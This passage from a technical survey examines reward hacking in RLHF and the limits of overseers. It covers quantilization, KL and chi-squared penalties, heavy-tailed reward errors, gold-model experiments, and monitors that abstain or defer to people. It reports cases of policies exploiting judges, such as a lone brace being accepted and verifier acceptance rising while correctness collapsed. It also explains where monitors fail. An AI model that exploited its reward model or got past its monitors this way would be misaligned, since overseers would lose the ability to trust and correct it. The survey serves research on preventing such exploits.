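If the problem is that some outputs become hundreds of thousands of times as likely, developers can cap that increase directly. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to do this called quantilization. A q-quantilizer ranks the starting policy's outputs by score and samples from the top fraction q (the top 10% if q is 0.1), in proportion to their original probabilities. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before, so if the starting policy produces outputs in an error set with probability p, the quantilizer produces them with probability at most p/q.

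The guarantee also covers harms of different sizes. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports Taylor's proof that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of the starting distribution, and a 0.01-quantilizer's is at most 100 times. The bound holds for any cost that is never negative, even one that nobody can write down. Among all methods with the same guarantee, the quantilizer achieves the highest expected score.

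Using a quantilizer instead of a KL-limited policy can lower the average score only slightly. If scores follow a normal distribution, the inequality used above implies that a policy limited to K nats can raise its average score by at most √(2K) standard deviations, or 4.47 for 10 nats. A quantilizer that picks from the top one in 10,000 outputs raises it by 3.96 standard deviations. When p is one in a million, at most 1% of the quantilizer's outputs are errors, compared with up to 76% for the policy limited to 10 nats.

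The loss is much larger when good outputs are rare. If one in a million drafts contains a correct proof, the same quantilizer produces one at most 1% of the time, because the cap applies equally to correct proofs and exploits. A KL limit of 10 nats would allow a policy to give correct proofs 76% of the time. Quantilization therefore suits tasks that the starting policy already does fairly well. It is a poor way to teach new abilities, which is where Gleave expects developers to rely most on the reward model.

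Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee for a score that leaves out part of what the designer wants. Suppose the score never underrates an output and overrates the starting policy's outputs by 0.01 points on average. It then overrates a 0.1-quantilizer's outputs by at most 0.1 points on average. The guarantee fails if the score can also underrate outputs without limit. The starting policy might then do well only because large hidden benefits offset its hidden harms, and a quantilizer could discard the outputs with the benefits and keep those with the harms.

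Carey also trained quantilizers on human demonstrations of three simulated tasks. In all three, they did better at the real task than an agent trained to maximize the flawed score, which exploited the score and did badly. In a task where a one-legged robot has to hop forward, picking from the top 1% did substantially better than simply imitating the demonstrations. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of these, a pinball game, was the only task of the three to which the guarantee applied. The guarantee concerns an exact quantilizer, while Carey's networks only approximated one from a few hundred or a few thousand demonstrations.

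MIRI also warns that quantilizers behave badly in repeated games. One reason is that the ratios multiply. An agent that picks each of ten actions from the top 10% can make a particular sequence of ten actions 10 billion times as likely as before. To keep the original guarantee, it would have to rank whole sequences instead of single actions, which is much harder to do by sampling.

### Chi-squared penalties

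A chi-squared penalty falls between a KL penalty and a hard cap. The chi-squared divergence is the average ratio under the trained policy, minus 1. Because it averages the ratios themselves and not their logarithms, a few enormous ratios are very expensive. If the divergence is at most C, the share of outputs in the error set is at most

p + √(p(1 − p)C)

Best-of-60,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 30,000. The policy that puts 76% of its outputs in the error set has the same KL divergence, but its chi-squared divergence is about 580,000.

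| Limit on the policy | Largest share of errors if p is one in a million | Largest share if p is one in a billion |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-60,000 | 6% | 0.006% |
| Quantilizer, top one in 60,000 | 6% | 0.006% |
| Chi-squared divergence of 30,000 | 17% | 0.5% |
| KL divergence of 10 nats | 76% | 52% |

Making errors a thousand times rarer reduces the first two limits a thousandfold and the chi-squared limit about thirtyfold, but hardly changes the KL limit. For the KL limit to guarantee an error rate of at most 1% for a policy at 10 nats, p would have to be below about 10^−437.

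A very high score also has a different effect under each penalty. Under a KL penalty, an output's ratio grows exponentially with its score, so 15 extra points at τ = 1 multiply it by 3.3 million. Under a pure chi-squared penalty of the same strength, the ratio grows linearly, and 15 extra points add only 7.5 to it. The chi-squared penalty therefore also slows learning when a high score is deserved. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) proposes a variant of DPO with both penalties in its objective, and argues that it avoids overoptimization when a policy learns from a fixed set of comparisons. For RLHF with a separate reward model, *Correlated Proxies* (2024) describes tests in which the researchers added an estimate of either divergence directly to the training loss.

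### Small movements can still do harm

None of these limits makes an imperfect score unhackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains at least one policy together with every policy sufficiently close to it. If the starting policy gives every output nonzero probability, the policies within 0.01 nats of it form such a set, and so do those within a chi-squared limit or a cap on ratios.

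*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the theorem by showing that harmful changes also exist within two sets of policies that might have seemed safer. The first set contains every policy whose expected reward is within some fixed margin of the best, and the second contains policies that nearly always take the same action in a given situation.

The paper also adds a condition that Skalse and colleagues had left out of their more hopeful result about finite lists of policies: the policies must not all lie on one line. Suppose the list contains a policy that always gives answer A, one that always gives answer B, and one that gives each half the time. Any score that doesn't tie A and B ranks the three in one of two opposite orders, so it either matches the ranking by true quality or reverses it. Checkpoints from a real training run are unlikely to all lie on one line.

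The paper is mainly about world models, learned models that predict the results of an agent's actions. An overseer that judges plans by simulating their results would depend on one. On any set of policies covered by the theorem, if a world model's ranking differs from the true ranking, it will rank some worse policy above a better one, unless one of the two rankings is a complete tie. Even limiting the agent to a finite list of policies doesn't, in general, prevent this for world models.

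But the size of the mistake has a limit. Suppose that each step earns between 0 and 1 points and that the model's predicted probabilities for each step are off by at most one in 10,000. Then, for planning horizons up to about 100 steps, no policy can score over a point higher than another in the model but over a point lower in reality. Making the model ten times as accurate extends this guarantee only to about 317 steps.

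### Heavy-tailed errors

The limits so far concern how often a policy makes errors, but the size of the errors matters too, because one enormous score can raise the average as much as thousands of modest ones. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) studied scores that are the sum of true quality and a heavy-tailed error, meaning one whose large values become rare more slowly than in any exponential distribution.

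Suppose the chance of an error above t points is 1/t². One output in a trillion then has an error above a million points. If a policy produces such outputs once in 100,000 times and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 10 points and its average quality hardly changes. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is about 0.00015 nats. If the errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, raising the average error by 10 points would take a divergence of at least 50 nats. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high average score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting policy and producing outputs that are no better on average.

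By contrast, when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the best policy provably reaches ever higher quality as developers weaken the KL penalty, provided that quality has no upper limit. Under slightly stronger conditions, the same contrast between heavy and light tails appears when developers select outputs with scores above a threshold. If errors had much heavier tails than quality, a quantilizer's gain in quality would therefore shrink toward zero as it became more selective.

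Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two reward models with openly available weights. One of them, Starling 7B, gave 16,000 outputs of a Llama chat model scores that were close to normally distributed. They then searched for token sequences with high scores. The best scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33, but the Llama model would write it with a probability of about e^−1340. A policy that wrote it 1% of the time would move 13 nats from the Llama model and raise its average score by only about 0.02.

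This is reassuring about extreme scores from one reward model, but less so about the errors themselves. Light tails aren't enough unless the errors are also independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues note that in practice they probably aren't. The judges that accepted a lone brace can't have heavy-tailed errors, because their scores never exceed 1. Policies still learned to exploit them when trained on hard problems, where honest attempts usually failed.

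### What experiments with gold models found

These theorems describe what could happen to a policy. Finding out what usually happens requires comparing a reward model's scores with true quality at many points in training, and collecting enough human judgments for this is expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimized policies against the proxies and tracked the gold score.

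With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score followed two simple curves:

best-of-n: d(α − β d)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α is the initial rate of improvement and β measures how quickly overoptimization sets in. For example, if α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 6.25 nats and is gone by 25 nats. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The decline shows that the proxies' errors were not just independent, normally distributed noise, because with such noise the gold score would have kept rising.

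In theory, a general policy can do much worse than best-of-n at the same KL divergence. In these experiments, reinforcement learning needed more KL divergence than best-of-n both to improve and to overoptimize, and it reached a higher peak gold score. Much of the change in the policy evidently had no effect on the score. Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence is a poor way to compare optimization pressure between methods. It is a poor warning sign for the same reason, because a small, targeted change can do more damage than a large change that is mostly irrelevant to the score.

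Larger proxies gave better results, with α and β changing smoothly with size. More data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. A policy of 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one of 1.2 billion, but it did not exploit the proxy more, and the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. This is only mild evidence against the worry that a fixed overseer will quickly fail as policies get stronger, because it covers only two sizes. A KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping early and didn't improve the gold score available at a given divergence, although this may depend on the training settings.

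Two years later, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, which have no separate reward model. It measured quality by how often GPT-4 preferred a policy's answers to those in the dataset. A correction for answer length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse. These results support Gleave's 2023 suspicion that DPO only hides the robustness problem.

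Gao and colleagues had found no clear formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues proposed one in September 2026. In their model, the quality of each answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution, so comparisons reveal nothing about answers that don't appear in them. With M comparisons, a policy knows something about at most 2M answers, and its gain is at most

σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2M)})

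where σ is the standard deviation of quality. (This assumes that every answer in the data is relevant to every prompt, and the limit is lower otherwise.) Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. The KL budget worth spending rises from 7 to 13 nats, or about 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in data. Beyond that, more optimization adds risk without adding any guaranteed benefit.

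They tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. With the smallest proxies and noiseless labels, the peak gold score followed the square root of log M with an R² of 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit, compared with 0.571 for a straight line in M. Log M without the square root fit almost as well, at 0.990, so the exact shape is uncertain, but the returns diminish steeply either way. The result applies only when developers choose all the comparisons in advance, so it doesn't cover labelling the policy's newest outputs, which Greenblatt recommends.

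### Ensembles and worst-case training

Ensemble methods train several reward models, which might not share the same exploitable errors, and lower an answer's score when their scores for it differ. This doesn't help with errors that all the models make, such as those from relying on the same weak cues.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, instead consider every possible true reward whose correlation with the learned score is r on the starting policy's outputs. They train the policy to do as well as possible on the worst of these. If training raises the average learned score by m standard deviations and the chi-squared divergence is C, true quality rises by at least

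r m − √(1 − r²) · √(C − m²)

standard deviations. The first term is the improvement that the correlation supports, and the second is the most that hidden errors could take away.

The guarantee is conservative. The RLHF experiment used a correlation of r = 0.4. If scores are normally distributed, this guarantees an improvement of about 0.11 standard deviations for best-of-2, 0.07 for best-of-3, and none for best-of-4. A correlation of r = 0.9 guarantees some improvement up to roughly best-of-50. If quality and score were jointly normal, quality would keep rising as n grows, so staying within the guarantee gives up much likely improvement to protect against errors that may not exist. The guarantee also fails if the policy produces outputs that the starting policy never would, because the correlation doesn't cover them.

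In experiments on traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and RLHF, worst-case training achieved better worst-case results than the method from *Correlated Proxies*, which subtracts a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence from the learned score. This is unsurprising because worst-case training optimizes for the worst case, and on the true reward it was only competitive. In the RLHF test, an ensemble improved only slightly on the starting policy. The learned reward in that test came from a model with 70 million parameters, and the true reward came from one with 8 billion.

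### Sign-certified training

Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, focus on a narrower kind of error. In GRPO and its variants, training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the average of its group and less likely if it scores below. A small error in the score can therefore reverse the direction of an update. For each answer, Ono and colleagues calculate how far the weights in the reward model's last layer would have to change before the answer crossed the group average. They call this distance the certified radius, an idea borrowed from defences for image classifiers, and multiply the update for each answer by

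1 − ε / radius

where ε is the size of change they want to guard against. With ε = 0.1, an answer with a radius of 0.5 keeps 80% of its update, and one with a radius of 0.11 keeps about 9%. Below 0.1 the multiplier is negative, so training treats the answer as if it were on the other side of the average.

They compared the method with four others, using gold models as judges. The table shows how often the gold model preferred a policy's output to a human-written reference. The ensemble has three reward models. BSPO changes how the reward model is trained to make it more robust, and AdvPO trains against a pessimistic estimate of the reward.

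| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1B | Summaries, Qwen 1.5B | Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | Summaries, Qwen 3B | Instructions, Qwen 1.5B | Instructions, Qwen 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 25.2% | 35.6% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 21.0% | 66.9% | 63.6% | 89.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.1% | 81.8% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
| BSPO | 40.4% | 78.3% | 50.0% | 63.1% | 31.3% | 43.8% |
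| AdvPO | 47.0% | 58.1% | 69.1% | 90.0% | 36.0% | 48.6% |
| Sign-certified | 60.0% | 66.0% | 72.0% | 91.2% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

On the instruction-following tasks, plain reinforcement learning left both policies worse than before training, and sign-certified training reversed this. The ensemble did worse than plain reinforcement learning on all four summarization tasks, perhaps partly because Ono and colleagues built it from smaller reward models to keep the total size comparable. The advantage of sign-certified training was largest with the smallest model and nearly vanished with Qwen 3B, where plain reinforcement learning already worked well on summaries.

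The method still needs a limit on how far the policy moves, because with a very weak KL penalty the gold score collapsed whether or not the method was used. But the penalties that worked in these experiments let the policy move much further than the theoretical guarantees cover. With the smallest model, plain reinforcement learning reached its best gold score at a divergence of around 100 nats. At that distance, the KL limit guarantees nothing about any error set with a probability above about 10^−44. The policy improved up to that point because training happened to find good answers before bad ones, which no theorem in this section predicts.

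Ono and colleagues also chose the settings for every method, including their own, that gave the best gold-model scores. Developers tuning a method this way need a trustworthy measure of quality at the end of training, and the only one they usually have is more human judgment.

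## Can an overseer be safe by declining to judge?

An overseer that recognized its own weak spots wouldn't have to judge every output correctly. It could abstain on an output and pass it to a person or a slower, better check. Gleave suggested this to Greenblatt, saying that a model might answer "I don't know" to an adversarial example. One theorem makes the idea look unpromising, because it shows that detecting small adversarial changes is nearly as hard as classifying the changed inputs correctly. Another theorem guarantees few errors even on inputs an attacker chooses freely, provided the overseer receives them all before deciding which to judge.

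### Detecting small changes

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2022) studies detectors, which are classifiers that can also reject an input. A detector withstands changes of up to size ε to an input if it labels the original correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every altered version within distance ε. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can use it to build a two-step classifier that never rejects an input and withstands changes of up to size ε/2.

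1. Run the detector on the input. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If the detector rejects the input, search everything within ε/2 of it for an input that the detector accepts, and use that input's label.

If an attacker has moved the input by at most ε/2, every point in the search lies within ε of the original, where the detector never gives a wrong label. The search always finds a point the detector accepts, because the original is in range and the detector accepts it. By the same reasoning, an error-correcting code that can detect six errors in a message can correct three.

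The search is infeasible in practice because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer has about 2 × 10^22 versions that differ in exactly three tokens. But the construction needs no new data, so limits on accuracy and data that hold for every classifier also hold for detectors that face changes twice as large. In the example with one reliable feature and 10,000 weak ones, a classifier with 99% ordinary accuracy had a robust accuracy of at most 19% when the attacker could shift each feature by 0.06. The same limit applies to a detector when the attacker can shift each feature by 0.12, even if rejecting an altered input counts as a success. (Tramèr's text halves the distance, but his theorem implies that it doubles.) Theorems about computational difficulty don't carry over, so a practical detector could exist where nobody can find a robust classifier.

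The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that withstands changes of size ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled neighbour within ε/2. This detector withstands changes of size ε, but it also rejects ordinary inputs near the boundary. For small changes, then, abstaining roughly doubles the size of change an overseer can withstand but has little other benefit.

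Tramèr used the theorem to check fourteen published detectors. For twelve of them, the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One detector for small photographs had a reported robust accuracy of 75% against changes of size 2.9, which implies a classifier with 75% against changes of 1.45. The best known classifier reached 30%. Another detector was reported to withstand changes to handwritten digits larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit. Most of the fourteen had been tested only against a fixed set of attacks, and stronger attacks later broke many of them.

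An impractical classifier with record robustness could exist, so the check casts doubt on the claims but doesn't refute them. Tramèr argues that lack of data limits robustness more than lack of computation does, and defences with mathematical guarantees fit his view. One certified classifier achieved 39% robust accuracy against changes of 4/255 per pixel, and a certified detector 37% against changes of 8/255.

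### Judging a whole batch

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) puts no limit on how far an attacker can move an input. The learner receives labelled examples from an ordinary distribution and a batch of unlabelled test inputs, which an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier may have chosen. It decides which test inputs to judge and which to reject. The correct labels must follow the same rule in training and testing, and that rule must belong to a known family with finite VC dimension.

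Without abstention, an attacker who found one error could fill the batch with copies of it. The learner also needs the unlabelled batch. Suppose inputs are numbers, and a number is labelled positive if it lies in some unknown interval. If the training examples include positives, the learner can reject the gaps between the outermost positives and the nearest negatives, and it will make no mistakes elsewhere. But if all 1,000 training examples are negative, the interval could lie in any gap between them. Without the batch, the learner would have to reject nearly every future input to rule out mistakes.

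With a batch of 1,000 test inputs, the learner can instead reject only the gaps that contain more than ten of them and answer "negative" everywhere else. The whole interval fits inside one gap, so the learner makes at most ten mistakes, whatever the attacker put in the batch. Ordinary inputs rarely bunch that closely, so the learner rejects only about 0.6% of an entirely ordinary batch.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, applies this idea to any suitable family of classifiers.

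1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Look for another classifier in the family that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the batch, counting only inputs that the algorithm hasn't yet rejected.
3. If there is one, reject every input on which the two disagree, and return to step 2.
4. If there is none, stop and use h on the remaining inputs.

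Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, the inputs that h still judges and gets wrong make up at most a share ε of the batch. Otherwise the algorithm would have continued, because the true rule would be a classifier of the kind that step 2 looks for. Rejectron never rejects a training example, and at most 1/ε comparisons define what it rejects, so it seldom rejects new inputs from the training distribution.

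With n labelled examples, n test inputs and a VC dimension of d, the guarantee holds with probability at least 1 − δ for

ε = √((2d/n) · log₂ 2n) + (1/n) · log₂(1/δ)

Rejectron gives a wrong verdict on at most a share ε of the batch and rejects at most a share ε of the ordinary inputs that the attacker started from. If d is 10 and n is a million, both limits are about 2%. Rejecting more inputs can lower the error rate, but for some families no method can keep the sum of the two rates below the order of √(d/n). Cutting both rates tenfold can therefore take a hundred times as many labelled examples and test inputs.

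For a reward model with a VC dimension of a million, the formula requires about 190 billion labelled examples to reach 2%.

### Why the theorems are compatible

Tramèr's detector must have a fixed rejection rule before the attacker acts, and that rule must withstand every small change to an input. Rejectron chooses what to reject after the attacker has committed to a batch of inputs, and has to handle only those inputs. Rejectron's result can't be turned into a robust classifier by searching near a given input, because the search might find an input outside the batch that h accepts and gets wrong.

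Rejectron's guarantee also permits some successful attacks. In a batch of a million outputs, an error rate of 2% allows 20,000 wrong verdicts. That may be acceptable in a low-stakes setting, but the guarantee is of little use for a monitor that has to stop a single catastrophic action.

### The cost of review

Training already produces the policy's outputs in batches, so developers could let the overseer choose which outputs in a batch to reject before it scores any of them, and send the rejected ones to people. This should work best against exploits that have become common. If a third of the outputs in a batch were the lone brace that fooled the mathematics judge, Rejectron would search for a rule that fits all the labelled examples but marks the brace as wrong, and if it found one, it would reject every brace.

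The guarantee limits rejections only of ordinary outputs, so a policy may change so much that the overseer rejects most of what it writes. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if no output becomes more than Λ times as likely as under the ordinary distribution, the rejection rate rises at most Λ-fold. Best-of-n makes no output more than n times as likely, so an overseer that rejects 2% of the starting policy's outputs rejects at most 4% under best-of-2 and 32% under best-of-16. From best-of-50 onwards, the limit is 100% and no longer useful. A KL penalty doesn't provide a useful limit either, since it can let a rare output become hundreds of thousands of times as likely.

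Suppose a round of training produces 100,000 outputs and each review takes five minutes.

| Share rejected | Outputs to review | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 | 167 hours |
| 32% | 32,000 | 2,667 hours |
| 90% | 90,000 | 7,500 hours |

A single round would therefore take one person from about a month to nearly four years. At the $200 per careful review in Shlegeris's example, it would cost between $400,000 and $18 million.

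Reviewers will probably have the most work when developers want to teach the policy something new, because an unfamiliar good answer may look as strange to the overseer as an exploit. Developers could skip the reviews and exclude outputs the overseer declines to judge from training, but the policy would then get no reward for real improvements that the overseer doesn't recognize. Penalizing those outputs would teach the policy to write only what the overseer is already sure about, including any errors it is sure about.

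### Outputs that arrive one at a time

A monitor usually can't wait for a batch of inputs. In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Goel, Hanneke and colleagues (2023) study a learner that receives one input per round. Each input comes either from a fixed ordinary distribution or from an attacker, and the learner never finds out which. It predicts or abstains, and then learns the correct label. Its total error is the number of wrong predictions plus the number of times it abstains on an ordinary input. Abstaining on an attacker's input doesn't add to this total.

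If the learner can abstain and knows the distribution of ordinary inputs, it can keep its total error over T rounds to the order of d² log T, where d is the VC dimension of the family it is learning, however many inputs the attacker adds. Without abstention, an attacker can force an unlimited number of mistakes even for a family as simple as thresholds on a line, where d is 1.

The problem is much harder when the distribution is unknown. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (Montasser, 2026) cites proofs that for some families with a VC dimension of 1, every method must make on the order of √T mistakes or √T needless abstentions over T rounds. Ignoring constants, that is 1,000 mistakes or 1,000 needless abstentions over a million rounds, compared with about 14 in total when the distribution is known.

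Montasser's own method needs no knowledge of the distribution and lets the attacker choose the labels too. It uses pairs of rules, one strict and one lenient, where the lenient rule approves everything the strict one does. A pair gives a verdict where its rules agree and abstains where they differ. Any rule that lies between the two must give the same verdict wherever they agree, so the pair never makes more mistakes than that rule. The method keeps many such pairs and gives less weight to those that make mistakes. For linear classifiers and some simple neural networks, it can limit both its needless abstentions and its mistakes beyond those of the best single rule to the order of T^(2/3) over T rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, that is about 10,000 in a million rounds.

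These guarantees fit oversight imperfectly because the theory does not penalize abstaining on an attacker's input, while in practice somebody has to review that input. An attacker who submitted 900,000 suspicious outputs could trigger as many reviews without violating the guarantee.

An overseer that defers to people usually gets labels only when it abstains, since nobody checks the outputs it accepts. Goel and colleagues instead assume that the learner gets the correct label every round, and Montasser also covers a learner that gets labels only when it doesn't abstain.

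### Stopping the whole run

Developers could also apply abstention to whole batches, testing whether each batch still resembles the training data and pausing the run if it doesn't. This may not be easier than deciding about each output. In *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026) prove that when nothing is known about the training distribution, anyone with an efficient test for batches can build an efficient method for rejecting individual inputs.

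When the test rejects a batch, it has distinguished the batch from the training data. Klivans and colleagues turn this into a weak method for telling whether a single input came from the batch or the training data, and use it repeatedly to divide the inputs into regions. In some regions the test passes, so a classifier works there. Other regions contain almost only test inputs, and the method rejects those. The remaining regions contain so few test inputs that mistakes there hardly matter.

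The equivalence also means the batch test is no easier to compute. Without assumptions about the training distribution, both tasks appear intractable even for linear classifiers. Klivans and colleagues show that this difficulty disappears for linear classifiers if the learner can query the labels of inputs it chooses before it receives the test batch. In oversight, this would mean having people judge invented answers as well as the policy's own.

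*Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues, 2026) gives efficient methods for several families when the training data follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a normal one. It also quantifies the effect of noisy labels. Suppose the best rule gets 1% of training labels wrong and makes no mistakes on the test inputs. The guarantee then limits errors to about 10% of test inputs if the learner may reject 20% of ordinary inputs, and to about 20% if it may reject only 10%. People's comparisons are often much noisier. If the best rule disagreed with a quarter of the training labels, the bound would guarantee nothing unless the learner could reject more than half of ordinary inputs.

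### Reward models that defer

An ordinary reward model cannot abstain. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) gives an example in which a strange response gets a score of 20 and a helpful one gets 8. The high score raises the group average to 9, so GRPO makes the helpful response less likely.

In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) built a reward model that sends uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge. The reward model compares two answers at a time and estimates its uncertainty from how far the pair lies from its training data. They avoided scoring each answer separately because such scores have meaning only relative to one another. Two reward models can therefore give different scores while ranking the answers the same way, which makes score differences within an ensemble hard to interpret.

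Pairs above an uncertainty threshold went to DeepSeek-R1, which is slower but more accurate. On RM-Bench, a test designed to expose reward models that judge by style, the reward model alone judged 68.0% of pairs correctly. Sending the least certain 44% to R1 raised this to 81.9%. Sending the same number of random pairs raised it to 77.1%, and having R1 judge every pair raised it to 88.1%. On the hardest pairs, deferring raised accuracy from 44.9% to 65.3%, compared with 78.9% for R1. Many of the remaining mistakes were therefore on pairs below the uncertainty threshold.

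In reinforcement learning the benefit was small. Sending 18.3% of pairs to R1 raised the policy's win rate on a standard benchmark from 28.1% to 29.8%, while sending a similar number of randomly chosen pairs raised it to 28.5%. The review load was also hard to predict. One threshold sent 24.1% of pairs to R1 on one benchmark and 26.7% on RM-Bench, but only 6.6% during training.

Other methods use labelled comparisons to set the threshold so that the judge's error rate provably stays below a chosen limit. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) has a judge shortlist answers and pick one only if it can certify the choice. Such guarantees typically require new cases to resemble the ones used to set the threshold, but optimization pressure changes the cases. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) suggests watching for drift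 and recalculating the threshold, but leaves open how people should handle the cases the judge declines to judge. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) also renews its guarantee for each new set of conditions.

Xu and colleagues trained for only one pass over about 20,000 prompts, so their experiment doesn't show whether a policy under more optimization pressure would learn to produce outputs that the reward model is confidently wrong about. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports results from training with a verifier that accepts or rejects each answer. During training, the share of answers the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. People who reviewed only the rejected answers would have had fewer to review as the policy got worse.

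Developers who let an overseer defer therefore also need to check a random sample of what it accepts. If one accepted output in 10,000 is an exploit, they need about 30,000 checks for a 95% chance of finding one.

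## Whether repeated correction is enough, and for which jobs

An overseer that can't withstand every attack, and doesn't always know when to abstain, may still be good enough if people keep correcting it. Greenblatt and Gleave disagreed about how many corrections this takes. Online learning, a branch of learning theory, gives exact answers for a simplified version of their dispute. Six corrections can be enough, or a million can be needed, or no finite number can be enough, depending on what the overseer has to learn.

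### Twenty mistakes or a million

In online learning, a learner and an opponent play a series of rounds. In each round, the opponent picks an input after seeing all of the learner's past verdicts, the learner gives a verdict, and the learner then finds out the correct one. In oversight, the learner is the overseer, the opponent represents the policy, and a person supplies the correct verdict. This setting is hard for the learner because the opponent may pick any input.

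Suppose the learner has N candidate rules, one of which is always right. The halving algorithm follows the majority of the rules that have made no mistakes so far. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the remaining rules drop out, but the right rule always remains. *Optimal Learning of Logical Semantics from Data* (2026) proves that the learner therefore makes at most log₂ N mistakes, whatever the opponent does. The limit is 19 mistakes with a million rules and 29 with a billion.

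The formula applies to two versions of the earlier example, in which 20 features of an answer might each mislead a reward model. Greenblatt's optimism fits the version where each feature is either misleading or harmless on its own. There are then 2^20 possible rules, or about a million, and the learner makes at most 20 mistakes. Gleave's worry fits the version where each combination of features must be judged separately. There are then about a million combinations and 2^1,000,000 possible rules, and the opponent can show every combination once and force a mistake each time.

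A large network could represent either kind of rule. A network with 70 billion 16-bit weights has up to 2^(1.1 trillion) settings, so the formula allows about 1.1 trillion mistakes. If corrections to real reward models generalize well, it must be because training favours simple rules, and the formula doesn't account for that preference.

### Endless mistakes on a line

Some rules are easy to learn from random examples but impossible to learn against an adaptive opponent. Suppose an overseer must learn the highest safe dose of a drug, which lies between 0 and 100 mg. If it sees 1,000 random doses with correct labels, it can put the cutoff between the highest dose labeled safe and the lowest dose labeled unsafe. On average, it will misjudge at most about 0.2% of new doses from the same distribution.

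An adaptive opponent starts by asking about a 50 mg dose. If the learner approves it, the opponent declares it unsafe and moves to 25 mg. If the learner rejects it, the opponent declares it safe and moves to 75 mg. Some cutoff always fits all the opponent's answers so far, and the remaining interval always has a midpoint, so the opponent can force a mistake in every round indefinitely. *The Dimension of Self-Directed Learning* (2024) arranges these midpoints in an infinite tree. Guessing at random would help only a little, because the learner would still be wrong half the time.

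The Littlestone dimension of a family of rules measures how many mistakes an opponent can force a learner to make. It is defined using trees with an input at each branching point and one branch for each possible verdict. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree in which every path from top to bottom agrees with some rule in the family. *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) restates Nick Littlestone's proof from the 1980s that the best possible learner makes exactly this many mistakes in the worst case.

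The best learner predicts whichever verdict would leave a family with the larger Littlestone dimension. If the prediction is wrong, the dimension falls by at least one. If it did not fall, both verdicts would leave families with the original dimension, and joining their trees under the current input would give a tree one level deeper than that dimension allows.

| What the overseer has to learn | Littlestone dimension | Corrections in the worst case |
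|---|---|---|
| Which one of a million outputs is bad | 1 | 1 |
| The highest safe dose, in whole milligrams from 0 to 100 | 6 | 6 |
| Which of 20 features are misleading | 20 | 20 |
| A separate verdict for each combination of 20 features | About a million | About a million |
| The highest safe dose, to unlimited precision | Infinite | No limit |

The number falls from infinity to six because rounding to whole milligrams leaves only 101 possible cutoffs. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) analyses the halving algorithm on grids like this one. Text is discrete too, so no real overseer faces an infinite dimension, but a finite one can still be far too large. *Online Learning of Neural Networks* (Daniely, Mehalel and Mossel, 2025) studies networks whose units output only +1 or −1. For some of these networks, the number of mistakes that any learner can be forced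 to make grows exponentially with the number of values in each input.

The limit on mistakes is smaller if the correct verdict depends on only a few directions in the input. With k such directions, and every input at least a distance γ from the boundary of each unit in the first layer, Daniely and colleagues prove a limit of about (1.5/γ)^k / γ², ignoring logarithms. This limit no longer depends on the total number of input values. For γ = 0.1, it is about 340,000 mistakes with three directions and 58 trillion with ten. The correct verdict in an overseer's task would therefore have to depend on very few directions for the guarantee to be practical.

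### Mistakes, checks and delays

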